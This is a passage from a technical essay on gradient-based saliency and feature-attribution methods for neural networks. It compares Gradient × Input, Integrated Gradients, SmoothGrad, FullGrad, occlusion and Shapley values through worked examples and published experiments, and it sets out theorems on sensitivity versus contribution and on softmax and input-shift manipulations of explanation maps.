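The gap can be wider for normalisation. A layer normalisation step subtracts the mean of a list of values and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become −1 and 1. The values 1 and 4 also become −1 and 1, as does any other pair in which the second value is larger. All the derivatives are therefore zero, even though the layer computed its outputs from its inputs. With longer lists the derivatives are not all zero, but Mehri and colleagues prove that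 Gradient × Input still sums to zero across the layer, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

When a network multiplies two of its parts together, Gradient × Input counts the result twice. Take y = x1·x2 at (2, 3). The output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2), so Gradient × Input gives each factor 6, for a total of 12. Attention layers, the main component of transformer networks, also multiply two parts together. They output a weighted average of vectors called values, and they compute the weights from the input too. The gradient includes the effect of a small change in the input on those weights, whereas the forward pass only applies them.

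Outside ReLU networks, the forward pass does not always determine the effective weights, so we can't simply use them everywhere in place of gradients. For y = x1·x2, we could call x1 the gate and give x2 all the credit, do the reverse, or split the credit equally, as Mehri and colleagues do when both factors are ordinary branches of the network. The multiplication itself does not favour any of these choices.

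Layer normalisation requires a similar choice. Mehri and colleagues treat only the standard deviation as a constant, so the first output in the example above has effective weights of 0.5 and −0.5, and the output is 0.5·1 − 0.5·3 = −1. Satkiewicz and colleagues also treat the mean as a constant, which gives weights of 1 and 0 and a constant term of −2, so the output is 1·1 − 2 = −1. Both calculations give the correct output, but only the first gives the second value any credit. Someone who insists that explanations use the network's own numbers still has to decide which numbers to call weights and which to call gates.

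### Replacing the gradient with effective weights

If the extra terms in the gradient were a serious fault, removing them should improve the maps. In 2024, Mehri and colleagues removed them from a vision transformer's gradient by holding the smooth gates, attention weights and standard deviations constant in the backward pass only. They then covered image patches in the order of their ranking in the maps and measured how much this damaged the predictions, averaging over four sets of images.

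The score for Gradient × Input rose only from 37.0 to 38.1, while a random ranking scored 26.9. On the X-ray set, one of the four, it fell from 25.5 to 21.6. A variant of FullGrad that adds up Gradient × Input maps from every layer rose far more, from 48.1 to 62.8. This suggests that the extra terms do harm, but that removing them is not enough to make a weak map good.

Satkiewicz and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2026, ran a broader comparison. They call the effective weights for a chosen output its pullback. In a ReLU network the pullback equals the gradient, so using it alone would not improve on the gradient. They therefore softened the gates in the backward pass. For a ReLU with input z, the backward gate is Φ(z/0.6), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They also softened max-pooling, so that values just below the maximum receive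 some credit. The predictions stay the same because the forward pass does not change.

Their reason is that a hard gate can hide part of a feature. A unit just below its threshold contributes nothing to the map, even though a tiny change in the image would activate it. If a unit's summed input is normally distributed around z, its average gate is a smooth function of this form. The softened pullback therefore roughly approximates an average over similar images, which SmoothGrad computes by adding noise.

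Softening the gates also departs from what the network did. At (1, 3) in the example network, the first hidden unit receives −1 and outputs 0. Its softened gate is Φ(−1/0.6), or about 0.05, so the weights become (−0.81, −1.10) instead of (−1, −1). These weights include a unit that contributed nothing to the output, and with the bias term they give −3.10 instead of the true −3.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. ResNet-50 and VGG11 are convolutional networks with ReLUs, and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) uses attention and smooth gates. Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with pullbacks in four procedures:

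- the plain input gradient
- SmoothGrad
- FusionGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights as well as to the image
- gradient ascent, which changes the image in five steps to raise the logit and uses the total change as the map

They scored the maps with five measures. Infidelity is the squared error from using a map to predict how the logit changes when patches are altered. Focus is the share of a map that falls on images of the right class in a mosaic. Faithfulness Correlation and Monotonicity Correlation measure whether changing higher-ranked features affects the logit more. Max Sensitivity is how much a map changes when the image changes slightly.

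Three networks, four procedures and five measures make 60 comparisons. Pullbacks did better in 46 and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. They did better in all 12 comparisons on Infidelity, all 12 on Focus and 11 of 12 on Max Sensitivity, but in only 11 of 24 on the two correlation measures. Five of the seven comparisons in which they did worse were on Monotonicity Correlation, three with PVT and two with VGG11. The other two were FusionGrad with ResNet-50 on Faithfulness Correlation and the plain gradient with PVT on Max Sensitivity.

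The plain gradient gives the clearest view of where the gains came from:

| Measure | ResNet-50, gradient | ResNet-50, softened pullback | PVT, gradient | PVT, pullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 83.29 | 5.99 | 8.91 | 6.26 |
| Focus (higher is better) | 0.634 | 0.746 | 0.557 | 0.617 |
| Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | 0.241 | 0.389 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| Monotonicity Correlation (higher is better) | 0.275 | 0.420 | 0.185 | 0.164 |
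| Max Sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.952 | 0.119 | 1.034 | 1.066 |

PVT is the fair test of whether effective weights give better explanations than gradients, because Satkiewicz and colleagues did not soften its gates. The plain pullback improved three measures on PVT, mostly by a little, and worsened two. Across all four procedures, the pullback did better than the gradient in 13 of 20 comparisons on PVT. The large gains came on ResNet-50, where the two maps differ only in the softening. When the researchers softened the ReLU gates half as much, Infidelity rose from 5.99 to 25.5, closer to the gradient's 83.3.

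The maps that improved most were the ones that departed from the forward pass, which makes the study harder to cite in support of the objection. They probably improved most because the altered patches in the Infidelity test are large enough to open and close many gates, and a map that averages over nearby gate settings predicts the effect of such changes better than the exact weights for one setting. None of the five measures checks whether a map's numbers had a role in the forward pass.

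Satkiewicz and colleagues also treat the look of their maps as important evidence. With ten steps of ascent, their method draws ostrich necks, eyes and beaks into photographs that contain no ostrich. The pictures are striking, but they show what would make the network respond more strongly to "ostrich", not what it responded to in the original photograph.

### The six methods one by one

The objection to using a backward pass applies equally to all six methods and weakens each only slightly. The methods do differ in whether their numbers occur in the forward pass and in what question they answer. The remaining version of the objection is about that question. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* describes input gradients as a measure of local sensitivity, and Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that anyone wants to know why a network made its prediction for one image rather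 than for an almost identical one.

| Method | Its numbers in a ReLU network | The question they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Effective weights, usually without their signs | How fast would the logit change? |
| Gradient × Input | Effective weights times input values | How much did each pixel add, given the gates? |
| Guided Backprop | Weights of an altered network | What pattern were the units responding to? |
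| Integrated Gradients | Effective weights averaged between the baseline and the input, times the change in each pixel | How does the change from the baseline divide up? |
| SmoothGrad | Effective weights averaged over noisy copies | How fast would the average logit change? |
| FullGrad, before it becomes an image | Effective weights times input values, plus bias terms | How does the whole logit divide up, given the gates? |

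Gradient × Input and FullGrad give the scores that most closely match numbers in the forward pass. In a ReLU network, their scores are the terms that add up to the logit, except that Gradient × Input leaves out the biases. Saliency shows the weights without the values they multiply, so it describes the network accurately but doesn't fully explain the output.

FullGrad's final saliency map is harder to defend than its formula. Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues doubt that the biases make the map convincing, and suspect that it looks good because it combines information from many layers.

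The objection applies differently to Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, because the effective weights they use come partly from other inputs. The average weights that Integrated Gradients uses at (2, 1) reproduce the output, but the network did not apply them to this input. SmoothGrad also mixes in other inputs' weights once the noise is strong enough to change a gate.

The objection is strongest against Guided Backprop, which drops terms that the forward pass included. At (2, 1), its weights give 4·2 − 2·1 = 6. This is what the first hidden unit adds to the logit, and it omits the −2 from the second unit.

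Smooth gates change this ranking. A single SiLU unit that receives 2 multiplies it by a gate of 0.88 and outputs 1.76. Saliency gives 1.09 instead of 0.88, and Gradient × Input gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. FullGrad makes up the difference with an implicit bias of −0.42, which the forward pass never adds. Integrated Gradients does better because it uses the average derivative between 0 and 2, which is 1.76/2 = 0.88, exactly the gate that the unit applied.

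## Sensitivity and contribution are different quantities

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Someone looking at a heat map usually wants to know about contribution, which is how much of the output is due to each feature. The two can differ even in a ReLU network, where the input gradient gives exactly the weights that the forward pass in effect applied to the input. A feature can have a weight of zero and still be the only reason for the output.

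Suppose a student needs 50 marks to pass an exam and gets 80. One mark more or less would not change the result, but the student passed because of the marks.

### A zero gradient for a feature that matters

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so f(2) = 1 and the gradient is 0. Saliency, Gradient × Input and Guided Backprop therefore all give x a score of 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

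Sundararajan and colleagues used this function to show that gradients violate their rule that a feature must get a nonzero score if it alone accounts for a difference in output. They named the rule "Sensitivity", which is confusing because it concerns what we call contribution here. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, satisfies this rule. On the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2 and the method gives 2 · 1/2 = 1. SmoothGrad's score depends on how often the noise reaches the sloping part. The score is about 0.16 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and practically zero when it is 0.1.

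FullGrad gives x a score of 0 and credits the whole output to the constant 1 at the front of the formula. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this because the scores from Integrated Gradients depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, for instance, Integrated Gradients would also give x a score of 0. FullGrad's score matches the arithmetic, since the network subtracted 0 from 1. But it subtracted 0 because x was large enough to close the gate, and a score of 0 for x doesn't show that.

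An input can also have a large gradient but contribute nothing to the output. For f = 5·x1 + x2 at (0, 3), the gradient is (5, 1), so x1 looks five times as important as x2. But x1 is zero, so the whole output of 3 comes from x2.

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. The network labeled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and most of the high-gradient pixels still lay outside the camera. They concluded that the areas were irrelevant to the label and that the gradient had failed to measure importance.

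The first conclusion is reasonable for this picture, but the second depends on what "importance" means. Blacking out an area is a large change, while the gradient estimates the effect of tiny changes. The background pixels could have had the largest effects per unit of change, even if those effects were all tiny, and still have contributed nothing to the label.

Sundararajan and colleagues also took 30 random ImageNet photographs and gradually brightened each from black to normal. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, and for most at about a fifth of normal brightness. A probability has to level off as it approaches 1, but the logits and the activity of intermediate layers levelled off too.

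These curves are good evidence that the network responds little to overall brightness near the original image, but weaker evidence about single pixels. The slope of such a curve at full brightness is the sum of all the Gradient × Input scores, which can be close to zero because large positive and negative scores cancel. For the camera picture, the average size of the pixel gradients did fall almost to zero at high brightness, but those were gradients of the probability, not the logit.

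In *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) accepted that gradients measure sensitivity by definition but disputed that sensitivity is the same as importance. Their experiments found that gradients do not necessarily identify the features responsible for a prediction. The one-line function above already supports this modest claim, which leaves open how often gradients miss such features in practice.

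### Contribution has no single value

If sensitivity is the wrong quantity, one might hope to measure contribution instead. The example network f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(2·x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) shows why this is harder than it sounds. With zero standing for the absence of a pixel, there are four cases:

| | x2 absent | x2 present |
|---|---|---|
| x1 absent | 0 | 0 |
| x1 present | 7 | 4 |

Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records how far the output falls, which gives (4, −3) here. These scores add up to 1, not 4.

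Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To compute them for a network, we start from the baseline, switch the features on one by one, and credit each feature with the change it causes. We then average over every possible order. If x1 comes first, it gets 7 and x2 gets −3. If x2 comes first, it gets 0 and x1 gets 4. The averages are (5.5, −1.5), which add up to 4. With more features, the general formula is

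φ_j = Σ [ |J|!·(d − |J| − 1)!/d! ] · ( v(J with j) − v(J) )

where d is the number of features, the sum runs over every group J that excludes feature j, and v(J) is the output when only the features in J are present.

| Measure at (2, 1), zero baseline | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 5.5 | −1.5 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20/3 | −8/3 | 4 |

Occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all assign the same amount for what each pixel does alone, which is +7 for x1 and 0 for x2. They differ in how they assign a further −3 that appears only when both pixels are present. Occlusion assigns the whole −3 to each pixel, which counts it twice. Shapley values split it equally. Integrated Gradients, which raises both pixels together, assigns −1/3 to x1 and −8/3 to x2.

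Sundararajan and colleagues point out that occlusion can also err in the other direction. If either of two features is enough to produce an output of 1, removing just one changes nothing, so both score 0. If the output needs both, each scores 1 and the total is 2. Shapley values give each feature 0.5 in both cases, so the scores sum to the output but no longer show whether one feature was enough or both were needed.

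Shapley values also depend on what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey list three common options: replacing missing features with one fixed baseline, averaging over many baselines, or averaging over the values that usually accompany the features that are present. Averaging over two equally likely baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 1), changes the Shapley values at (2, 1) from (5.5, −1.5) to (4.25, −0.75). Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

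The forward pass at (2, 1) does not settle how much each input contributed, because the network never computes its output for the other three cases in the table. Someone who uses only that pass gets FullGrad's terms of 6, −3 and +1, and the 6 overstates the effect of removing x1. So a critic who says that gradients measure the wrong quantity still has to say which quantity counts as contribution.

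### Methods grouped by what they measure

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, sort the methods into four groups:

- Some measure sensitivity, such as Saliency and SmoothGrad.
- Gradient × Input and layer-wise relevance propagation estimate contributions relative to a fixed reference, usually zero.
- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT measure contributions relative to a baseline that the user picks.
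- Shapley-based methods average such contributions over many baselines.

They also put Guided Backprop and FullGrad in the first group, without testing them. Neither fits well, because Guided Backprop does not compute true rates of change and FullGrad's terms add up to the output.

Koenen and Wright then trained networks on artificial tabular data in which every feature added its own term to the outcome. In one experiment with 12 features, they measured how well each feature's scores correlated with its true term across 1,000 test cases. The correlations for Saliency and SmoothGrad scattered around zero for continuous features and were often strongly negative for features with only two values. Integrated Gradients with an average baseline and the Shapley-based methods did well.

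In another experiment, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and the task was to identify those ten. The plain gradient was almost perfect for linear effects and for categories, and did well on non-linear effects. Integrated Gradients with the average baseline was clearly weaker, and Gradient × Input performed very poorly on non-linear effects.

Both results follow from what the methods measure. For a linear term such as 5·x, the gradient is always 5, while the contribution varies with x, so the gradient is a poor guide to how much a feature added in one case. But it can be a good guide to whether the network uses the feature at all, because an irrelevant feature has a gradient close to zero whatever its value. The contribution can be close to zero even for a relevant feature, if the feature's value is near the baseline.

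Koenen and Wright attribute most disagreement between methods to different baselines. That may be true of their data, which had no interactions between features. In the example network, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients use the same baseline but give different results, because the two pixels interact.

### Why one map cannot serve both purposes

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no saliency map can, in general, satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. The tension between sensitivity and contribution is behind this result. Weak dependence means that the map stays the same wherever one linear formula applies. Their version of completeness requires only that some fixed rule can recover the output from the map and the input, which is broader than requiring the map to add up to the output.

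The theorem applies to piecewise linear functions and to saliency maps with one number per feature. It holds "in general" but not in every case, because the plain gradient has both properties for ReLU networks without biases. The gradient is constant in each linear region, and its dot product with the input equals the output.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the problem with a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1 and 3·x1 + x2 when both exceed 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives attributions of (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The function equals 3·x1 + x2 at all three points, so they find it counter-intuitive that x2 ever looks as important as x1.

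Their function is 0 everywhere else, so it has jumps that a ReLU network cannot reproduce. But the function x1 + 3·x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1) has no jumps and gives the same scores. Each input has its own terms, so occlusion and Shapley values agree with Integrated Gradients. At (1.5, 1.5), x2 adds 3.5 and x1 adds only 2.5. A small increase in x1 would now have three times the effect of the same increase in x2, so the scores seem wrong only if they are expected to show sensitivity.

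The theorem therefore gives no reason to call either kind of map unfaithful. Neither property is a test of faithfulness, since a map can lack one of them and still accurately measure what it is meant to measure.

### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight explanation methods as versions of one procedure. Each method fits a linear model to the network over a set of altered inputs and uses that model's weights as the explanation. The methods differ in the inputs they use and in how they measure the error of the fit.

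| Method | Altered inputs over which the linear model should match the network |
|---|---|
| Saliency | The input plus vanishingly small noise |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus noise of a chosen size |
| Gradient × Input | Copies of the input that are very slightly dimmed |
| Integrated Gradients | Copies dimmed by any amount, down to black |
| Occlusion | Copies with one feature removed |
| KernelSHAP, a way to estimate Shapley values | Copies with random groups of features removed |

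For the four gradient methods, the error is the average squared distance between the network's gradient and the linear model's. A linear model has the same gradient w everywhere, and the w with the smallest average squared distance from a set of vectors is their mean, so the best fit is the network's average gradient. SmoothGrad, for example, computes this average over noisy inputs. Guided Backprop and FullGrad fall outside the scheme.

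Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one set of inputs, its error on some other set is at least as large as the gap between the network and the best linear model overall. Near (2, 1), the formula 3·x1 − 3·x2 + 1 fits the example network exactly, but at (0, 1) it gives −2 while the network outputs 0. If the network is itself linear, the gap is zero, and the theorem doesn't rule out a linear explanation that fits everywhere.

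Their experiments illustrate this with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 statistics about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. Which methods did best depended largely on how they altered the features. When they set the features to zero, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, occlusion and KernelSHAP did best. When they added random noise instead, Saliency and SmoothGrad did best.

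Once a user has specified the changes of interest, one fit is best for them, so the theorem does not make all methods equally good. Han and colleagues also recommend Saliency and SmoothGrad for continuous data, because on a linear model these return the model's weights, while Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input return each weight times its input. Koenen and Wright consider the same linear model but hold that an ideal method should return the weight times the input. The two groups agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether an explanation should describe sensitivity or contribution, which the linear case cannot settle.

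Two networks with the same outputs for every input get the same linear approximations, even if they compute those outputs in different ways. A good fit can therefore show only that an approximation is faithful to a network's behaviour, not that it is faithful to the process that produced that behaviour.

### What a complete score cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees only an attribution score and must infer how the model behaves near the input. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether increasing some feature would help. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score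 depends only on its own function.

The idea behind the proof is visible with a single feature. Completeness then forces the score to equal the output minus the baseline output, whatever happens in between. With a baseline of 0, these three functions get the same score at x = 2:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Complete score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 − 2·ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
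| 2·x − 4·ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

A score of 2 is therefore compatible with an output that is rising, flat or falling. For any two kinds of local behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models, one with each behaviour, that have the same score. Someone using only the score to tell the two kinds apart cannot guarantee better results than a coin toss. For instance, someone who always identifies rising models correctly will misidentify some falling ones.

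The proof requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range of values the user is asking about. It also requires the class of possible models to include functions that match the chosen behaviour inside that range but behave differently outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second requirement.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be much more reliable for trained networks than for the constructed ones. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect, or which features had large effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to perturbed inputs, sometimes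 did much better on the tabular data. On the images, all the methods were close to random guessing.

The image result also counts against gradients, but each test there changed only one pixel. When the researchers tried much smaller changes, the computed output sometimes did not change. Most people read heat maps by region, which these experiments did not test.

The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It does not apply to Saliency or SmoothGrad, which are not complete, and it does not make a complete score false. The score of 2 in the table is the correct amount by which the output rose from the baseline, but it does not measure how the output would respond to a small change in x.

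Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that made such a mistake. It took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. But a Shapley value can be zero because a feature raises the output in some combinations with other features and lowers it in others.

They suggest testing the question of interest directly by running the model many times. For example, the question might be whether changing the values of ten pixels under a watermark by 5% can shift an output by more than 1%. They calculate that, if the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 forward passes would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This guarantee is strong, but the test takes far more computation than one backward pass and answers only one question.

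### The gradient as an answer about small changes

These results suggest a defence of gradient maps. A gradient map correctly describes how the output would respond to very small changes in the input, and it is wrong only if someone presents it as a measure of something else. Smilkov and colleagues accurately called such maps "sensitivity maps". In the table above, the slopes distinguish the three functions, which a complete score does not.

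Bilodeau and colleagues support the defence with a proof that, for small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the changes are. As stated, the result for gradients uses one definition of "small enough" for a whole class of models, which works only if the class limits how abruptly its models' gradients can change. At x = 2, the constant function 0 and the function 100·ReLU(x − 2.001) both have a gradient of 0, but raising x by 0.01 increases the second function by 0.9. For any single model some change is small enough, but the gradient does not show how small it has to be.

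In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues make this limit precise for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of inputs that the prediction alone left possible. Knowing that a model is differentiable, and even knowing a maximum for its slope, is not enough to make its gradients informative, because bending a function in a tiny area around the input can give it almost any gradient there without changing its predictions on the sample. Gradients become informative once we know a limit on how fast the slope can change.

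The result extends beyond gradients. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. Like the theorem about complete scores, the result concerns what a user can safely infer about an unknown model, so a gradient may still describe a particular network well over a useful distance.

They propose giving users more information with the explanation, such as how stable the gradient is around the input. In the example network at (2, 1), if only x1 changes, its slope stays at 3 for every value above 0.5. If only x2 changes, its slope stays at −3 from −1 to 4. Removing an input means setting it to zero, which is within the range for x2 but not x1, so the gradient predicts only the effect of removing x2.

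## Gradients that change while the prediction stays the same

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. The probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of class i and the sum runs over all the classes. Only the differences between logits matter here, so logits of 104 and 101 give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 1. A saliency map usually explains a single logit, and it can therefore contain information that has no effect on the prediction.

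### One function added to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this fact into an argument against gradient maps. Take any function g of the input and add it to every logit. This multiplies every exponential by exp(g), which cancels:

exp(z_i + g) / Σ exp(z_j + g) = exp(g)·exp(z_i) / (exp(g)·Σ exp(z_j)) = p_i

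The probabilities stay the same for every input, and so does the training loss. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇z_i to ∇z_i + ∇g. Since g can be any function, the new gradient can be almost anything.

Suppose the example network's output, f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(2·x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), is the logit for "dog", and a second class, "cat", has a logit of 1 for every input. At (2, 1) the logits are 4 and 1, so the probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or 0.953. If we add 10·x2 to both logits, they become 14 and 11 and the probability is still 0.953, but the gradient of the "dog" logit changes from (3, −3) to (3, 7). The new map gives x2 a large positive score, although brightening x2 makes "dog" less probable in both networks.

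| Explanation of the "dog" logit at (2, 1) | Original network | After adding 10·x2 to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, with signs | (3, −3) | (3, 7) |
| Gradient × Input | (6, −3) | (6, 7) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (20/3, −8/3) | (20/3, 22/3) |
| Occlusion | (4, −3) | (4, 7) |

Occlusion goes wrong in the same way even though it uses no gradients, so the problem comes from explaining a logit rather than from taking derivatives. The altered network computes 10·x2 in its forward pass, so a map that includes this term accurately describes how the network produced the logit. Someone who traced the forward pass up to the logit would include the term too.

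Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG19, a large image classifier. They summed the activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then drew maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer. The maps computed from the logits now highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze". The maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

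They also point out that further training would not remove the added term, because the loss does not depend on it. The same mathematics suggests that ordinary training does not create a large shared term either. The derivatives of the usual loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the last layer's weights across classes at its random starting value, which is small when there are many classes. A shared term can still grow if the earlier layers feed it larger activations, but its growth does not itself reduce the loss.

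### Explaining a difference or a probability instead

The natural reply is to differentiate something that the shift cannot affect. In the example, the gradient of the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit is (3, −3) in both networks, because 10·x2 cancels. The probability works too. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give its derivative as

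∂p_c/∂x = p_c · ( ∂z_c/∂x − Σ p_i·∂z_i/∂x )

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the logits' derivatives. A term shared by every logit adds the same amount to ∂z_c/∂x and to this average, so it cancels. For "dog" the result is (0.136, −0.136) before and after the shift.

Both options have drawbacks. A difference of logits requires the user to pick a second class, and the map for "dog rather than cat" may not resemble the map for "dog rather than sofa". The gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain. With two classes this only rescales the map, but noise affects very small values more. Lerma and Lucas therefore prefer probabilities for methods that average over a path, such as Integrated Gradients, but acknowledge that logits may be better for methods prone to vanishing gradients.

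*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, found that gradient-based and integration-based maps located the relevant region better when they explained logits rather than probabilities. Shared terms were probably not a serious problem in the networks it tested.

Srinivas and Fleuret anticipated part of this reply. The shift does not change the gradient of the loss or of the probability, but they showed that the loss gradient is unreliable for another reason. Adding ε·sin(m·x) to the loss changes it by at most ε, while the derivative can change by as much as m·ε. They do not discuss differences of logits, but the same method works for those too. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x2) to the "dog" logit alone changes the probability by less than 0.0001 and the derivative of the logit difference with respect to x2 by up to 10.

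This result is weaker than the softmax shift because the prediction changes slightly. The added slope also reverses about every 0.0003 units of x2, so SmoothGrad's noise would average it away. This is another case where the gradient is correct only over a distance too short to be useful.

A theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) is harder to answer. Realistic images fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. The theorem shows that someone can freely choose a function's derivatives at right angles to such a surface without changing the function's values on it. Suppose every real image in our example satisfies x1 = 2·x2. Adding 5·(x1 − 2·x2) to the "dog" logit alone changes no predictions for real images, but the gradient at (2, 1) becomes (8, −13). The gradients of the logit difference and the probability change too.

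Only the slope along the surface is the same in both networks. Raising x1 twice as fast as x2 increases the logit at the same rate in each, since 2·3 − 3 = 3 and 2·8 − 13 = 3. The networks give different outputs on unrealistic images, so a critic cannot call them the same model, but anyone who tested them only on real photographs would see no difference.

### Why real gradients look structured

The gradients of trained networks often trace the object in the picture, which is puzzling if gradients can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an accidental model of what images look like. One can read exp(z_i) as proportional to the joint probability of the image and class i. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of the logit then shows how to change the image to make it more typical of the class. Softmax discards the information about how probable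 the image is overall, which is the part that the function g can alter.

They hypothesised that gradients look meaningful when this accidental model matches real images. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version was trained with score matching, which pushes the gradients towards those of the true distribution of images. Another did roughly the opposite, and a third simply penalised large gradients. They then used each network's gradients to generate images and checked whether a separate classifier could recognise them.

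| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The saliency maps followed the same pattern, both when judged by eye and in a test that deleted low-ranked pixels. The researchers also used the gradients of all four networks to explain the ordinary one, and those of the score-matched and penalised networks did better than the ordinary network's own. This is the most awkward result for gradient maps, because a map from a different network can't describe the ordinary network's computation. Its success must come from features of the images that both networks respond to.

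The experiment only partly supports the hypothesis. The penalty on large gradients contains no model of images, but it produced the best generated images, so smoothness may matter more than a match with the data. Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why ordinary training would produce any match.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a different account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Their account uses the gradients of probabilities, which the softmax shift does not affect. They prove that, for very small noise, a gradient lies along the surface of realistic images exactly when the network reacts little to noise that leaves the surface. An ideal classifier's gradient would also be zero in parts of the image that carry no information about the class. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, increasing the robustness training at first reduced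 the response to unrealistic noise, and the gradients looked more like those of an image generator. Increasing it further made both the gradients and the accuracy worse.

On this account, a clear-looking gradient indicates that the network has learned to ignore irrelevant changes. It is evidence about the network's general behavior, not about how the network reached a particular prediction.

### A constant shift of the input

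One can also keep the logits the same and change how the input encodes an image. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and compensated by changing each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m, where w is the unit's weights and m is the shift. Every unit then receives the same sum as in the first network, and both networks have an accuracy of 98.3%.

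The same change to our example turns the input (2, 1) into (1, 0), and the hidden units into ReLU(2·x1 − x2 + 1) and ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1). Their values are still 3 and 2, the output is still 4, and the gradient is still (3, −3), but Gradient × Input changes from (6, −3) to (3, 0).

In the MNIST test, plain gradients and Guided Backprop gave identical maps for the two networks, while Gradient × Input did not. Integrated Gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a black image, whose pixel values changed with the shift. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged. Kindermans and colleagues did not test FullGrad, but its pixel scores are the same as those of Gradient × Input, so it would also fail.

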